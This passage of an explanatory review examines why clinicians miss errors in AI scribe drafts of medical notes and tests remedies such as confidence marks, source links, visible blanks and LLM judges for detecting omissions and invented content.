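People will even accept false accounts of their own answers. Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, showed 54 people a four-minute film of a kidnapping and asked them to rate statements such as "The older man wears glasses". An experimenter secretly changed three of each person's answers with stickers on the form. Minutes later, another experimenter read the answers back and asked the participants to explain them. The participants accepted 39% of the altered answers. When they filled in a second questionnaire about the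 film, their answers had moved in the direction of the alteration in 68% of the cases where they had accepted it, while 19% of the unaltered answers changed.

Even participants who corrected an altered answer were often influenced by it. In 64% of corrections, the new answer was closer to the false one than the original had been. Hardly anyone suspected a trick while discussing the answers, and one participant apologised for being "sloppy" when filling in the form.

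Like these altered forms, a draft note presents someone else's text as the reader's own account. But participants in the kidnapping experiment had to defend the false answers aloud and then took the second test straight away. Some may have repeated an answer to seem consistent. A clinician who reads a draft silently might be less affected, or more affected because hours have passed since the visit. Neither this experiment nor the police report study tested doctors or notes.

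Poor memory doesn't explain every case in which people accept a false version. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* cites a field study in which researchers secretly swapped the faces that eyewitnesses had picked from a line-up. Witnesses who noticed the swap at once had been no more accurate in their original choice than those who missed it. People can apparently remember well and still fail to use the memory at the right moment.

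### Smooth text

Readers can overlook an error even when they know the correct fact. In 1981, the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered "two", although they knew the story was about Noah. Moses is also an Old Testament figure, so the name fits well enough for people to read on. In the same way, a clinician could read "the last two days" where the patient had said "two hours" and miss the error despite remembering the conversation.

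Text that is easy to read may get less scrutiny. In a 1999 paper, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz reported that people were somewhat more likely to judge statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" true when the text's colour made them easy to read against the background. A scribe's draft is easy to read because of its clear grammar and standard headings rather than its colour, but the effect on the reader could be similar.

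Fluent writing may make errors harder to notice. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with trainee GPs in Germany, some participants named fluent and plausible answers as a possible source of bias, and three described a case in which a model's answer had nearly swayed them. *Augmentation or erosion?* also considers it plausible that fluent, assured language increases automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly. Fluency will remain the least certain of these explanations until someone tests whether clinicians miss the same factual errors more often in polished drafts than in clumsy ones. Clumsy text might not help, since a reader who is busy repairing sentences has less attention left for the facts.

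### Do training, warnings and experience help?

The physicians in the Pakistani trial had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Wrong advice still lowered their scores. The course may have reduced the harm, but the trial included no untrained physicians for comparison.

People may not notice when AI has misled them, which is a difficulty for any training. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students diagnosed cases before and after consulting AI. Overall, it made them more accurate. The diagnoses of 65 students improved, but those of 26 got worse. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so they could tell that it had changed their minds, but apparently not whether the change was for the better.

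Physicians at the Davis health system had to watch an 11-minute video before they could use the AI scribe, which is far less training than the 20-hour course in Pakistan. Ketchersid, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, interviewed 25 physicians there, 18 of whom had used the scribe. Some could not recall what the video covered, and others could not recall watching it. Most described their approach as "trust but verify", though one admitted that their trust was "maybe too high" and another presumed that the scribe understood Pashto.

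Distrust made some of these physicians more careful. Those who worried about lawsuits proofread closely, but the extra work also discouraged them from using the scribe. Another physician came to trust the scribe more with use, after it captured more context than they had expected. That trust is reasonable if the drafts are good, but a physician who misses the errors in a draft will also think it is good.

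Telling people to look for errors only partly protected them in the police report experiment. Explaining the machine's advice has done no better. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Pictures explaining the AI's reasoning did not significantly protect the clinicians.

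Experience helps with some parts of the problem. In the mammography study, very experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions less often than beginners, and in the proofreading test, senior radiologists caught far more planted errors than residents. But in the visual search studies, professionals became as reluctant as novices to report rare targets. Experience seems to improve the ability to recognise an error more than it prevents this reluctance. It also can't help a doctor who has forgotten a patient check which painkiller that patient said they took.

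Practice with feedback has had the most encouraging results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce misses of rare targets, including having two people search together and making people respond more slowly. The only one that worked was inserting short periods in which targets were common and participants learned whether they had been right, though this also increased false alarms.

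Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, instead scattered single test items through the task, with known targets and feedback. People then missed fewer rare targets, but the benefit depended on how often the test items had contained that target. Eye tracking showed that people looked more towards features of the targets they had practised on, without inspecting more of the display. Raka and colleagues point out that nobody has yet shown that this kind of practice improves the checking of scribe notes. If the result carries over to those notes, a clinician who has practised on wrong doses will get better at finding wrong doses, but may be no more likely than before to notice that the diagnosis is missing.

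## Does marking uncertain passages or linking them to the source help?

Practice can make people better at checking a whole note. Software could instead show them where to look, by marking the passages most likely to be wrong or by linking each sentence to the part of the conversation it came from.

### Where an uncertainty mark comes from

Many speech recognisers give each word in a transcript a confidence score between 0 and 1. In a recogniser like Whisper, the simplest score is the probability the decoder gave the word when choosing it. The software then marks every word scoring below a threshold. If a door slams while a patient names a diabetes drug, "metformin" might score 0.5 and the words around it 0.99. With a threshold of 0.8, the software would mark only "metformin".

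Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested how well confidence scores identify speech recognition errors. They ran nine recognisers, including Whisper and services from Amazon and Google, on 90 three-minute English recordings and marked the words that scored below a threshold. They picked the best threshold for each transcript, which nobody could do in practice because it requires knowing where the errors are. Even so, the marks covered only 36% to 64% of the wrong words, depending on the recogniser, and only 41% to 55% of the marked words were wrong.

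The language model that drafts the note also computes a probability for each word. A low probability is harder to interpret here, because it may only mean that several wordings are acceptable. A sentence could begin "patient reports", "patient describes" or "patient complains of", so each gets a modest probability even though none is wrong. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) describes the same problem in AI-written code. A new variable could have many suitable names, so any one of them may get a low probability, which a programmer may mistake for a sign of error.

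Another method avoids this problem by comparing meanings instead of words. The model writes the same draft several times, and the software groups the versions that mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, measures how widely the versions are spread across the groups. In its simplest form, with pᵢ as the share of versions in group i, it is:

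H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose six of ten drafts list ibuprofen, three list nifedipine and one lists no painkiller. The entropy is then 0.90, and the software would mark the entry. If all ten drafts list the same drug, the entropy is 0, even if they word it differently.

*Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review* applies the same idea to medical transcripts. It proposes comparing the output of several speech recognisers to decide which passages a person should check first.

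### What a calibrated score promises

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right. For example, 90% of the words with a score of 0.9 should be correct. Most modern recognisers are overconfident. In the test by Kuhn and colleagues, the average score across the nine recognisers was about 0.95, which implies one wrong word in 20. Their average word error rate, which also counts missing words, was 11%, or about one error for every nine words.

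Developers can correct for this by rescaling the scores on recordings with known transcripts, but the correction may not work for other kinds of recording. Scores also tend to be less reliable when the transcript is worse, so they may help least with recordings made in noisy rooms.

Confidence scores help a reader find errors only if wrong words score lower than correct ones. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee this. A recogniser that gets 95% of words right and gives every word a score of 0.95 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which words to check.

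A reader probably cares most about how many errors are unmarked. Bedi and colleagues built a system called CARE to limit this number. A separate model compares each summary with its source and flags possible errors. The researchers used summaries with known errors to choose a flagging threshold at which no more than 15% of summaries should contain an unflagged invented sentence. In a test on other summaries of patient visits, the figure was 12.2%.

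This limit applies to the average over many similar summaries, and a hospital with different patients or a different scribe would have to reset the threshold. Whether the system meets the limit also depends on who defines an error. The system was supposed to leave no more than 15% of omissions unmarked on average. In a small set of visit summaries, it left 6.7% unmarked according to one clinician's view of what the summaries should have included, and 21.0% according to another's.

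### Errors that marks tend to miss

*SpanUQ* (2026), a paper on marking uncertain passages in AI-written text, warns that drafts disagree least on confident hallucinations, where the model repeats the same false claim every time. For example, if the recogniser adds "I take metformin" to a transcript, all ten drafts may list diabetes in the patient's history, and the entropy would then be 0.

Marking low-probability words has a serious weakness for clinical notes. It is likely to miss many plausible errors, because their words fit the context and so tend to get high probabilities.

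Marking uncertain passages doesn't reveal omissions, because there are no words to mark. When Kuhn and colleagues compared the transcripts with what people had said, they found 7,489 missing words, nearly a fifth of all errors by a rough estimate, and none had a confidence score. Similarly, if a note leaves out allergies, there is no entry to mark.

Software can help clinicians find omissions by marking the transcript instead of the note. Bedi and colleagues built a system that highlights sentences in the source that seem important but do not appear in the summary. For a typical visit, it highlighted about 15 of the 52 sentences in the conversation and found 89% of the omissions, though only about a third of the highlighted sentences were real omissions. With long hospital records, it had to highlight 62% to 66% of the text to meet its target, so a clinician would save little time by reading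 only the highlighted text.

### Do readers catch more errors with marks?

*On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition* (Vertanen and Kristensson, 2008) reports an early experiment that measured marked and unmarked errors separately. Sixteen people each dictated 40 short paragraphs, and the recogniser got 8.5% of the words wrong. For half of the paragraphs, the software underlined doubtful words in red, with a stronger red for lower confidence. The participants then clicked on every error they could find, without seeing the original text.

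Participants found 84% of the errors with underlining and 81% without, a difference that could easily be chance. They found 92% of the errors that were underlined, compared with 81% of the errors in similarly doubtful words in paragraphs without underlining. They found 71% of the errors that the recogniser was confident about when other words were underlined, and 82% when none were. This drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.085), but it would explain why underlining helped so little overall. The researchers think it plausible that people trusted the underlining and stopped checking the other words.

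Vasconcelos and colleagues asked 30 programmers to correct AI-written code in three tasks, with ten minutes for each. In one task, the software highlighted words with a low probability. In another, it highlighted words that most programmers in an earlier group had changed. In the third, it highlighted nothing.

| Highlighting | Tests that the corrected code passed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 9.3 minutes |
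| Words with a low probability | 30.0% | 9.6 minutes |
| Words that earlier programmers had changed | 50.0% | 8.6 minutes |

The differences in tests passed were not statistically significant, but programmers were significantly faster with highlights based on earlier edits than with those based on probability. This suggests that highlights need to point to likely corrections. A hospital could perhaps use its clinicians' past edits to predict these. But clinicians make many edits for style or billing and rarely correct the errors they overlook, so a model trained on their edits would probably be good at marking clumsy phrasing but bad at marking plausible errors.

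With the highlights based on earlier edits, programmers left 87% of the unmarked words unchanged, compared with 79% of all words when nothing was highlighted. The unmarked words needed fewer corrections, so this doesn't show that programmers overlooked more errors. In one task, the highlight marked an obvious mistake, but fixing only that left a rarer fault in the code. Three of the nine programmers who saw this highlight missed the rarer fault, as did three of ten with probability highlights and two of eleven with none. These numbers are too small to tell whether the highlights made a difference.

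Kuhn and colleagues tested whether underlining uncertain words helps people correct transcripts from Whisper, a modern speech recogniser. Thirty-six native German speakers each corrected three transcripts while the recording played once without pauses. One transcript had no underlining, one had about 4% of its words underlined, and one had 13% to 21% underlined. The corrections reduced the word error rate by 47%, 48% and 45%, respectively, so the underlining made no detectable difference.

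People were much more likely to change an underlined word than another word when few words were underlined, but there was no clear difference when many were. Of the 16 participants who commented on the marks, seven said they had started to ignore them. The researchers did not report separately how many unmarked errors people corrected, so the study can't show whether people checked the other words less carefully. The time pressure was also unusual, and clinicians who can stop and replay the recording might benefit more from the marks.

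Of these experiments, only the small study by Bedi and colleagues described earlier involved clinicians. About half of its 75 reviews had flags. In those reviews, 79.0% of omissions were either highlighted by the software or found by the clinician, and the average review took no longer than without flags. But the 79.0% includes every omission the software highlighted, even if the clinician ignored it. The clinicians themselves marked 60.3% of omissions in reviews with flags and 50.4% in reviews without them, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

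The study gives some indirect evidence on unmarked errors. The software missed about 43% of the omissions, and the clinicians found roughly half of these, about the same as their overall rate without flags. So there is no sign that the flags stopped them from looking for other omissions, although the ones the software missed may have been easier or harder to find than the rest.

The clinicians, however, edited invented sentences about equally often whether or not the software had flagged them. By the study's average figures, roughly three in four flags on the visit summaries were false alarms, which may have given the clinicians reason to disregard them. According to an automated check, the clinicians' edits also fixed a similar share of omissions with and without flags. Clinicians may therefore notice an omission and still not add the missing information to the note.

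### When marks do more harm than good

Whether marks help overall depends on how many errors they cover and how much less carefully people check the unmarked text. Suppose that readers catch 35% of errors when a note has no marks. With marks, they catch 80% of the marked errors but only 20% of the unmarked ones. These figures are invented, but the calculation works the same way with real ones. If marks cover a share m of the errors, readers catch:

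80% × m + 20% × (1 − m)

| Share of errors with a mark | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| No marks in the note | 35% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 25% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 65% |

In this example, marks help only if they cover more than a quarter of the errors. If they cover just 10%, readers catch fewer errors than they would without marks, even though a marked error is much easier to find.

The break-even point is lower if people keep checking the unmarked text. If they still caught 30% of unmarked errors, marks would have to cover only 10% of all errors to be useful. In the experiment by Vertanen and Kristensson, marks raised detection by 11 percentage points for marked errors and lowered it by 11 points for unmarked ones. If both effects are real, the marks had to cover half of the errors to break even. They seem to have covered about 60%, which fits the small overall gain.

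A speech recogniser's confidence scores may flag enough of the errors in a transcript. They can't flag errors that the language model adds while drafting the note, such as recording a planned ECG as done, because the recogniser got those words right. To use the scores to mark passages in the note, the scribe would also have to track which transcript words each sentence came from.

The total can also stay the same while readers miss different errors. Using the same invented figures, suppose that half of the errors are omissions, which are never marked, and the other half are commissions, half of which are marked. Marks then cover 25% of all errors, so readers catch 35% in total, as before. But they now catch 50% of the commissions and only 20% of the omissions. A hospital that measured only the total would not notice that its signed notes had become less complete.

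### How a source link works

A source link lets the reader check a sentence without judging how likely it is to be wrong. According to Abridge's instructions for its scribe, *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence*, a clinician can select text in the note to highlight the matching passage of the transcript, then play the audio of that passage.

Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, explain in detail how their software makes such links. It links summaries to older notes in a patient's record, but the same method could link a draft note to a transcript:

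1. The software splits the source into sentences.
2. A model turns each sentence of the source and the summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Sentences about similar things get similar lists.
3. The software compares each summary sentence with every sentence in the source note, using a measure called cosine similarity. A score of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction.
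4. It links the summary sentence to the source sentence with the highest score. If the score is at least 0.70, it classes the summary sentence as verified.
5. When the reader clicks on the summary sentence, the software opens the source and highlights the linked sentence.

A good link can expose a plausible error in seconds. A clinician who clicks on the halved paracetamol dose described earlier will see the prescribed dose in the transcript. The nifedipine entry would probably lead to the patient's remark about ibuprofen, the closest match in the conversation. In both cases, the reader doesn't need to remember the visit. But if the recogniser misheard the word, only the audio will show the error.

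### Why a link is not proof

Similarity measures whether two sentences are about the same thing, not whether one supports the other. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two versions of a long sentence, one saying that funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available", had a similarity of 0.96. When the researchers negated one of them, the similarity rose to 0.98. Software with a threshold of 0.70 would class either sentence as verified by the other, although they now contradict each other. If a scribe turned "no fever" into "fever", the link would probably still lead to the right passage. A reader who opened it would see the error, but one who relied on a "verified" label would not.

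A link can also lead to a genuine passage that leaves out relevant context. The scribe that recorded a thumb splint as applied could link this entry to the clinician's proposal to use one. The clinician withdrew the proposal immediately afterwards, but a reader would learn this only by reading past the highlighted sentence. The software tested by Parambath and colleagues highlights only one source sentence, even if the summary sentence draws on several. Participants considered this sufficient, but the study did not test whether it was.

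In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often quotations fully support the claims next to them. They had 14 language models answer 222 questions about guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, with a word-for-word quotation for every claim. Claude Opus 5 gave a genuine quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations supported every detail of only 37.1%. The best models had full support for 72% to 78% of their claims. Another language model judged the support, so the exact figures depend on how strict it was.

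Most of the remaining claims were partly supported. For many of them, the researchers found other passages in the same guidelines that supported the rest of the claim, which raised the figure for Claude Opus 5 to 85.1%. The problem was therefore mostly incomplete quotation, not invention. In a clinical note, though, the unsupported detail may be the dose or the side of the body. A reader who sees that the link leads to the right drug may not notice that the linked passage doesn't give the dose.

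Links don't help readers find omissions, because only sentences in the note can have links. If a patient mentioned an allergy and the note left it out, a reader who opened every link would find support for every sentence and still not learn about the allergy.

### Do clinicians open the links?

There seem to be no published figures on how often clinicians open source links in their own notes, although scribe companies could presumably count the clicks. Parambath and colleagues had 46 medical students and doctors try their links on invented patient records. Participants rated the software 86 out of 100 for usability, and some said the links made the summary easier to trust. The researchers, one of whom works for the company Abstractive Health, did not measure whether participants found more errors or checked the summary faster, so the greater trust could be a disadvantage.

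The participants said they wanted to check statements that were clinically important or unexpected. This is a sensible use of limited time, and it would lead many clinicians to check a new drug or a surprising diagnosis. But plausible errors usually look ordinary, so a clinician who checks only what looks odd will rarely open the links that would expose them.

Links may still save time for people who would have checked anyway. In a pilot described in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians reviewed the records of heart failure patients using summaries linked to the original documents. Those who relied on the summaries often finished faster, without losing accuracy. They had both the summary and the links, so the result doesn't show how much the links contributed.

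According to training slides from Epic (2024), the tab with Abridge's links is available to clinicians only until they sign the note. A colleague who doubts a statement a month later can't use that tab to check it.

### Leaving a blank

When the audio is unclear, a scribe could leave a visible blank instead of guessing. In the chest pain consultation described earlier, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible and the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. The entry could instead have read "Allergies: answer inaudible", with a link to that moment in the recording. A clinician who didn't remember the answer could listen again or ask the patient.

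A blank may be safer than a marked guess because the clinician has to recall the answer without a suggestion. The experiments on false reports suggest that reading "aspirin", even underlined in red, could influence what a clinician remembers. But a hurried clinician might fill a blank with "none known", and nobody seems to have compared blanks with marked guesses in clinical notes.

Blanks can show where a word may be missing. The recogniser used by Vertanen and Kristensson produced several possibilities for each moment of the recording, including silence. If silence ranked highest but with low confidence, the software left an underlined blank in the text, which was wider when confidence was lower. These blanks reveal some words missing from the transcript, but not facts that the language model leaves out of the note.

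Software that leaves blanks where confidence scores are low will still miss invented text with high scores. If the threshold is too strict, it will also remove correctly transcribed words, as happened when researchers retrained a small Whisper model to produce no text more often. A simpler rule would be to leave an entry blank whenever no passage in the transcript supports it. The software would need to check that a passage actually supports the entry, since a similarity score could match a question about allergies with an invented answer.

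Blanks are most useful for facts that only the conversation can supply, such as a newly prescribed dose or the answer to a question about allergies. The patient's name and sex should come from the hospital's record instead. As Fox and colleagues point out, a scribe in real use also has the date of the visit, so it can legitimately work out what "yesterday" means.

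## Can a second AI model find the errors that a reader misses?

Deciding whether a passage supports an entry takes some understanding of both, so developers often give the job to a second language model. This model, called an LLM judge, compares a note with its transcript and reports errors. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in health care, describes one that scored summaries of patient records in 22 seconds each, while physicians took about 10 minutes. Its scores agreed closely with the physicians', but a judge can give sensible overall scores and still overlook a wrong dose or a missing allergy.

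### Two ways to measure a judge

Researchers can test a judge on pairs of notes that are identical except for one error. The judge scores each note separately. Paired discrimination is the share of pairs in which it gives the flawed note the lower score, with a tie counting as half. A judge that always ranks the pair correctly gets 1, and one that guesses gets 0.5. The measure works only in a test, because it requires a copy of each flawed note without the error, which a hospital checking new notes would not have.

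In ordinary use, the judge sees one note and either flags it or lets it pass. Measuring its performance requires both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, since a judge that flags every note will detect every error.

A judge model can be good at telling which of two versions of a note contains an error but bad at telling whether a single note contains one. Suppose it gives a flawed note 8.1 out of 10 and the corrected version 8.3. It has ranked the pair correctly, but if correct notes from other visits score anywhere between 7 and 9, any threshold that flags the flawed note will also flag some correct ones.

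### What the judges missed

For their August 2026 study of LLM judges, Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes. They had language models list the facts in each transcript and correct a note until it contained them. Then they made a flawed copy by removing one fact (298 pairs) or by adding or altering one (202 pairs). Removing a fact was difficult because nearly a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in a note. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 55 failed a check by other models.

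The researchers tested eight judge designs on 495 of the pairs, all using the same GPT-family model. The designs covered every combination of three choices. The judge checked either only that the transcript supported the note, or also that the note was complete. It either answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. The researchers either asked it once, or asked it eight times and combined the answers. The table shows three of the eight designs.

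| Judge design | Paired score, added or altered content | Paired score, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Correct notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes or no, asked once | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support and completeness, yes or no, asked once | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness, 0 to 10, asked eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Across all eight designs, the paired scores were 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The low omission scores are unsurprising for judges instructed to check only support, but those that also checked completeness did little better. The judges that checked completeness either flagged about a third of the correct notes or missed more than 90% of the notes with an omission.

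Performance depends partly on the model. When the researchers ran two of the designs on a Gemini model, one design flagged about 20% of the notes with an omission and 2% of the correct notes. Its paired score was still much higher for added or altered content (0.96) than for omissions (0.68).

The researchers also ran the best of the eight designs on 300 texts from MEDEC, the physician-labelled collection described earlier, which has no omissions and no transcripts. It found 51% of the errors at a false-alarm rate of 10%, a sensitivity of about 1.3. The two doctors who read MEDEC texts had sensitivities of 1.1 to 1.7, though they read a different selection. The same design's sensitivity to omissions in the researchers' own notes was only about 0.1.

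### Why different instructions did not help much

Fox and colleagues think that the question "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing to check. The model can compare a wrong dose in a note with the dose in the transcript, but if the note omits an allergy, it has no words about the allergy to prompt a comparison.

In AbsenceBench, a 2025 test outside medicine, language models compared an original text with an edited copy. They found most of the insertions but far fewer of the deletions. Adding markers where text had been deleted removed much of this difference, but nobody can add such markers to a clinical note without already knowing what is missing.

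If this explanation is right, changing how the judge answers the same open question should not help much. The researchers first tried rewording the question. The judge that their company, Composo, uses in its product had instructions saying that omissions are not errors. Deleting that line reduced the detection rate for omissions from 16% to 13%, while adding an instruction to report important omissions raised it to 26%. All three versions flagged 12% of the correct notes, so the added instruction improved detection without increasing false alarms. But 12% was above the 10% that the researchers considered workable, and the paired score was still only 0.56.

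Voting helped even less. Asking the judge eight times instead of once raised the paired score on omissions by 0.01 to 0.05, depending on the design. Asking again doesn't help if the model overlooks a missing allergy for the same reason every time.

The researchers also used GEPA, a program that tests instructions on examples, has a language model study the mistakes, and then rewrites the instructions. The best rewritten instructions for an ordinary judge raised the paired score by 0.004 on 47 consultations that GEPA had not used, which is well within chance variation.

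### Checking a list of facts

The researchers got better results by replacing the open question with many specific ones. Their pipeline works in four steps:

1. A model reads the transcript alone and lists the facts that matter clinically, about 39 per consultation. It never sees the note, so the note cannot influence the list.
2. Another model removes duplicates and unsupported items and grades how serious it would be to leave out each remaining fact.
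3. A model looks for each fact in the note and records whether it is fully present, partly present or absent. A further check reviews the facts marked absent.
4. The software flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

If a patient mentions an allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic, it goes on the list in step 1. In step 3, a model can search the note for that allergy. If it is missing, the flag names it, so a clinician knows what to look for.

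The pipeline flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the correct ones. It detected 39.7% of the omissions graded critical.

In a test on 47 consultations, flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission. A simpler method, flagging notes whose share of listed facts fell below a threshold, caught 7.6% with the same number of false alarms, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes that share. Correct notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%.

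The second version came from one of the GEPA searches. Its best prompt told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check each one, but the test settings did not let the judge reason before answering. When it could reason first, the judge used the same prompt and flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the correct ones. It caught 58.9% of the critical omissions.

This single prompt costs about 5 cents per note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline. But it returns only a score, and any score below 10 counts as a flag. The clinician learns that something may be wrong with the note and has to reread the transcript to find out what.

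Further tests suggest why the list helps. On the 47 consultations, an ordinary judge had a paired score of 0.57 on omissions. The paired score rose to 0.63 when the judge had the pipeline's list but still gave one overall score, to 0.67 when it could reason but had no list, and to 0.70 when it had both. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a separate verdict on each fact without extra reasoning, reached 0.79. The list therefore accounts for only part of the gain, and most of the gain seems to come from requiring a verdict on every item.

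In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, clinicians chose the key facts and several models voted on whether a summary included them. The models' agreement with the majority of seven physicians was 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.67 for a single expert. Models may therefore be quite good at looking up facts once someone has decided which ones matter. Deciding which facts matter is harder to automate, and a hospital could not ask clinicians to list them for every visit.

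Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, also let the model repair the draft. Their software extracts medical concepts from the transcript, finds those missing from the note and tells a model to add each one that the transcript supports. The revised notes covered up to 7 percentage points more of the content in clinicians' own notes. The clinician still has to check the added sentences, and a note that includes every concept mentioned in a visit could become too long to read carefully.

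### What fact checking leaves out

A check for missing facts can overlook invented ones. If a note lists every drug the patient takes and adds nifedipine, all the facts from the transcript are still present. The pipeline's paired score on added or altered content was only 0.66, lower than that of any of the eight simple designs, while the single prompt scored 0.98. A hospital that used the pipeline would need another judge to look for unsupported statements.

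Neither version could detect when a fact was missing from its main place in the note but still appeared elsewhere. Of the 57 such notes in the test, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four, which is about what its false-alarm rate alone would produce.

Letting these notes pass may be a mistake, even though the fact is still there. In 55 of the 61 cases that the researchers built, the remaining mention was under a different heading, where a doctor may not look for it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section of the note separately, but they have not tested this.

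### Did the test favour the method?

The researchers built their test notes by listing the facts in a transcript and checking them against a note. The pipeline finds omissions in much the same way, and its first step uses the same model that wrote those lists. It might therefore do well only because it repeats the steps that produced the answer key.

In reply, Fox and colleagues wrote a separate, deliberately simple fact-checking program that used different prompts and a different model to list the facts. Its paired score on omissions was about as high as the pipeline's. Their method of listing facts recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had written down for the same consultations. Finally, a physician reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten.

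The separate program is good evidence that the result does not depend on one set of prompts or one model. It can't show that the facts on the lists are the ones clinicians would want in a note, because it used the same test notes. The physician's verdicts are more direct evidence on that question, but there were only ten, the physician was one of the researchers, and their company designed the pipeline. The researchers acknowledge that no independent clinician has labelled the omissions in their test, and they have published the notes and prompts so that others can.

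### What the flags would mean in 1,000 notes

The value of a flag also depends on how common omissions are. The Davis physicians reported them in 18% of drafts. If the test results held for 1,000 such drafts, the single prompt would flag 66 of the 180 with an omission (36.9%) and 51 of the 820 without one (6.2%).

| In 1,000 notes, 180 of them with an omission | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
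| Notes flagged | 66 | 117 |
| Rightly flagged | 44 | 66 |
| Wrongly flagged | 22 | 51 |
| Notes with an omission that pass unflagged | 136 | 114 |

A clinician who rechecked the 117 flagged notes would find an omission in slightly more than half of them, which is enough to justify the effort. But another 114 notes with an omission would go unflagged. The flags would also be less reliable with a better scribe. If only 5% of notes had an omission, the single prompt would flag about 77 in every 1,000 notes, and only 18 of those flags would be right.

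These rates changed on real scribe notes. The researchers ran both versions on 261 notes from their census of three scribes, of which 87 had a confirmed omission and 174 had no confirmed error of any kind. The pipeline had a detection rate of 51.7% and a false-alarm rate of 22.4%. The single prompt's detection rate rose to 85.1%, but its false-alarm rate rose to 44.2%. At these rates, the single prompt would flag about 516 of 1,000 notes, and only 153 of those flags would be correct.

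The researchers attribute this to how they made their test notes. Each flawed note lacked one fact and was otherwise complete, while commercial scribes leave out many small things. Some of the false alarms may actually be real omissions, because the census used a strict standard and probably missed errors.

A stricter threshold lowered the single prompt's detection rate to 32.2% and its false-alarm rate to 5.2% on the same notes. That is close to its original performance, but the researchers chose and tested the threshold on those notes, so the result may be too good. With the original threshold, the false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes. A hospital would have to set its own threshold using its own notes, and someone would first have to check which of those notes are complete.

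The pipeline's flags were informative even on these notes. It flagged 45 notes with a confirmed omission, and in 34 of them it identified the omission that the census had found, according to an automatic comparison of the wording. This result also weakens the circularity objection because nobody had removed those facts on purpose, although the same group's AI reviewers had confirmed the omissions.

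### Checking statements against the patient's record

A judge can also check a note against a patient's existing record instead of the transcript. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) does this with summaries of hospital stays. It splits a summary into short statements and searches the patient's earlier notes for up to 50 relevant facts per statement. A language model then decides whether those facts support the statement, fail to support it or do not address it.

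At least three clinicians labelled each of the 13,070 statements about 100 patients in the final test set (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*). The system agreed with the clinicians on 93.2% of statements, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%, according to Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text*.

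This does not quite show that the system checks facts better than a clinician. The researchers compared the system with the clinicians' majority vote, which smooths out individual mistakes, but compared the clinicians with one another. Most statements in the AI-written summaries were supported, so a system could agree with the clinicians very often and still miss many of the unsupported ones. When at least one clinician called a statement unsupported, the clinicians' labels matched only about a third of the time. Selecting statements this way guarantees some disagreement, but it is still hard to say how well any system detects such errors.

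The patient's earlier record is a useful second source for checking a scribe's note, but a poor replacement for the transcript. It could expose a wrong dose of a drug already on record, and it remains available after the hospital deletes the recording. But it would contain neither a drug first prescribed during the visit nor an invented one, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The system also cannot find omissions, and it treats everything in the record as true, so an old mistake could appear to confirm a new one.

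CARE, Bedi and colleagues' system for flagging possible errors to clinicians, checks separately for invented and missing content. On 46 documents, it flagged 88% of the unsupported sentences that clinicians had identified. Its search for omissions, described earlier, resembles the fact-list method. This search found a much larger share of omissions than either version in the Fox study, but it also gave clinicians far more text to check.

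### Would the judge share the scribe's blind spots?

A judge model that works from the transcript will miss the speech recogniser's errors, because its fact list will repeat them. If it learned from text similar to the drafting model's, it may also accept the same unsupported inferences, such as adding diabetes because a patient takes metformin. In the preprint of *VeriFact*, Chung and colleagues used one model to write the summaries, split them into statements and judge them. They gave it different instructions for each task, but that does not remove a false association that affects all three.

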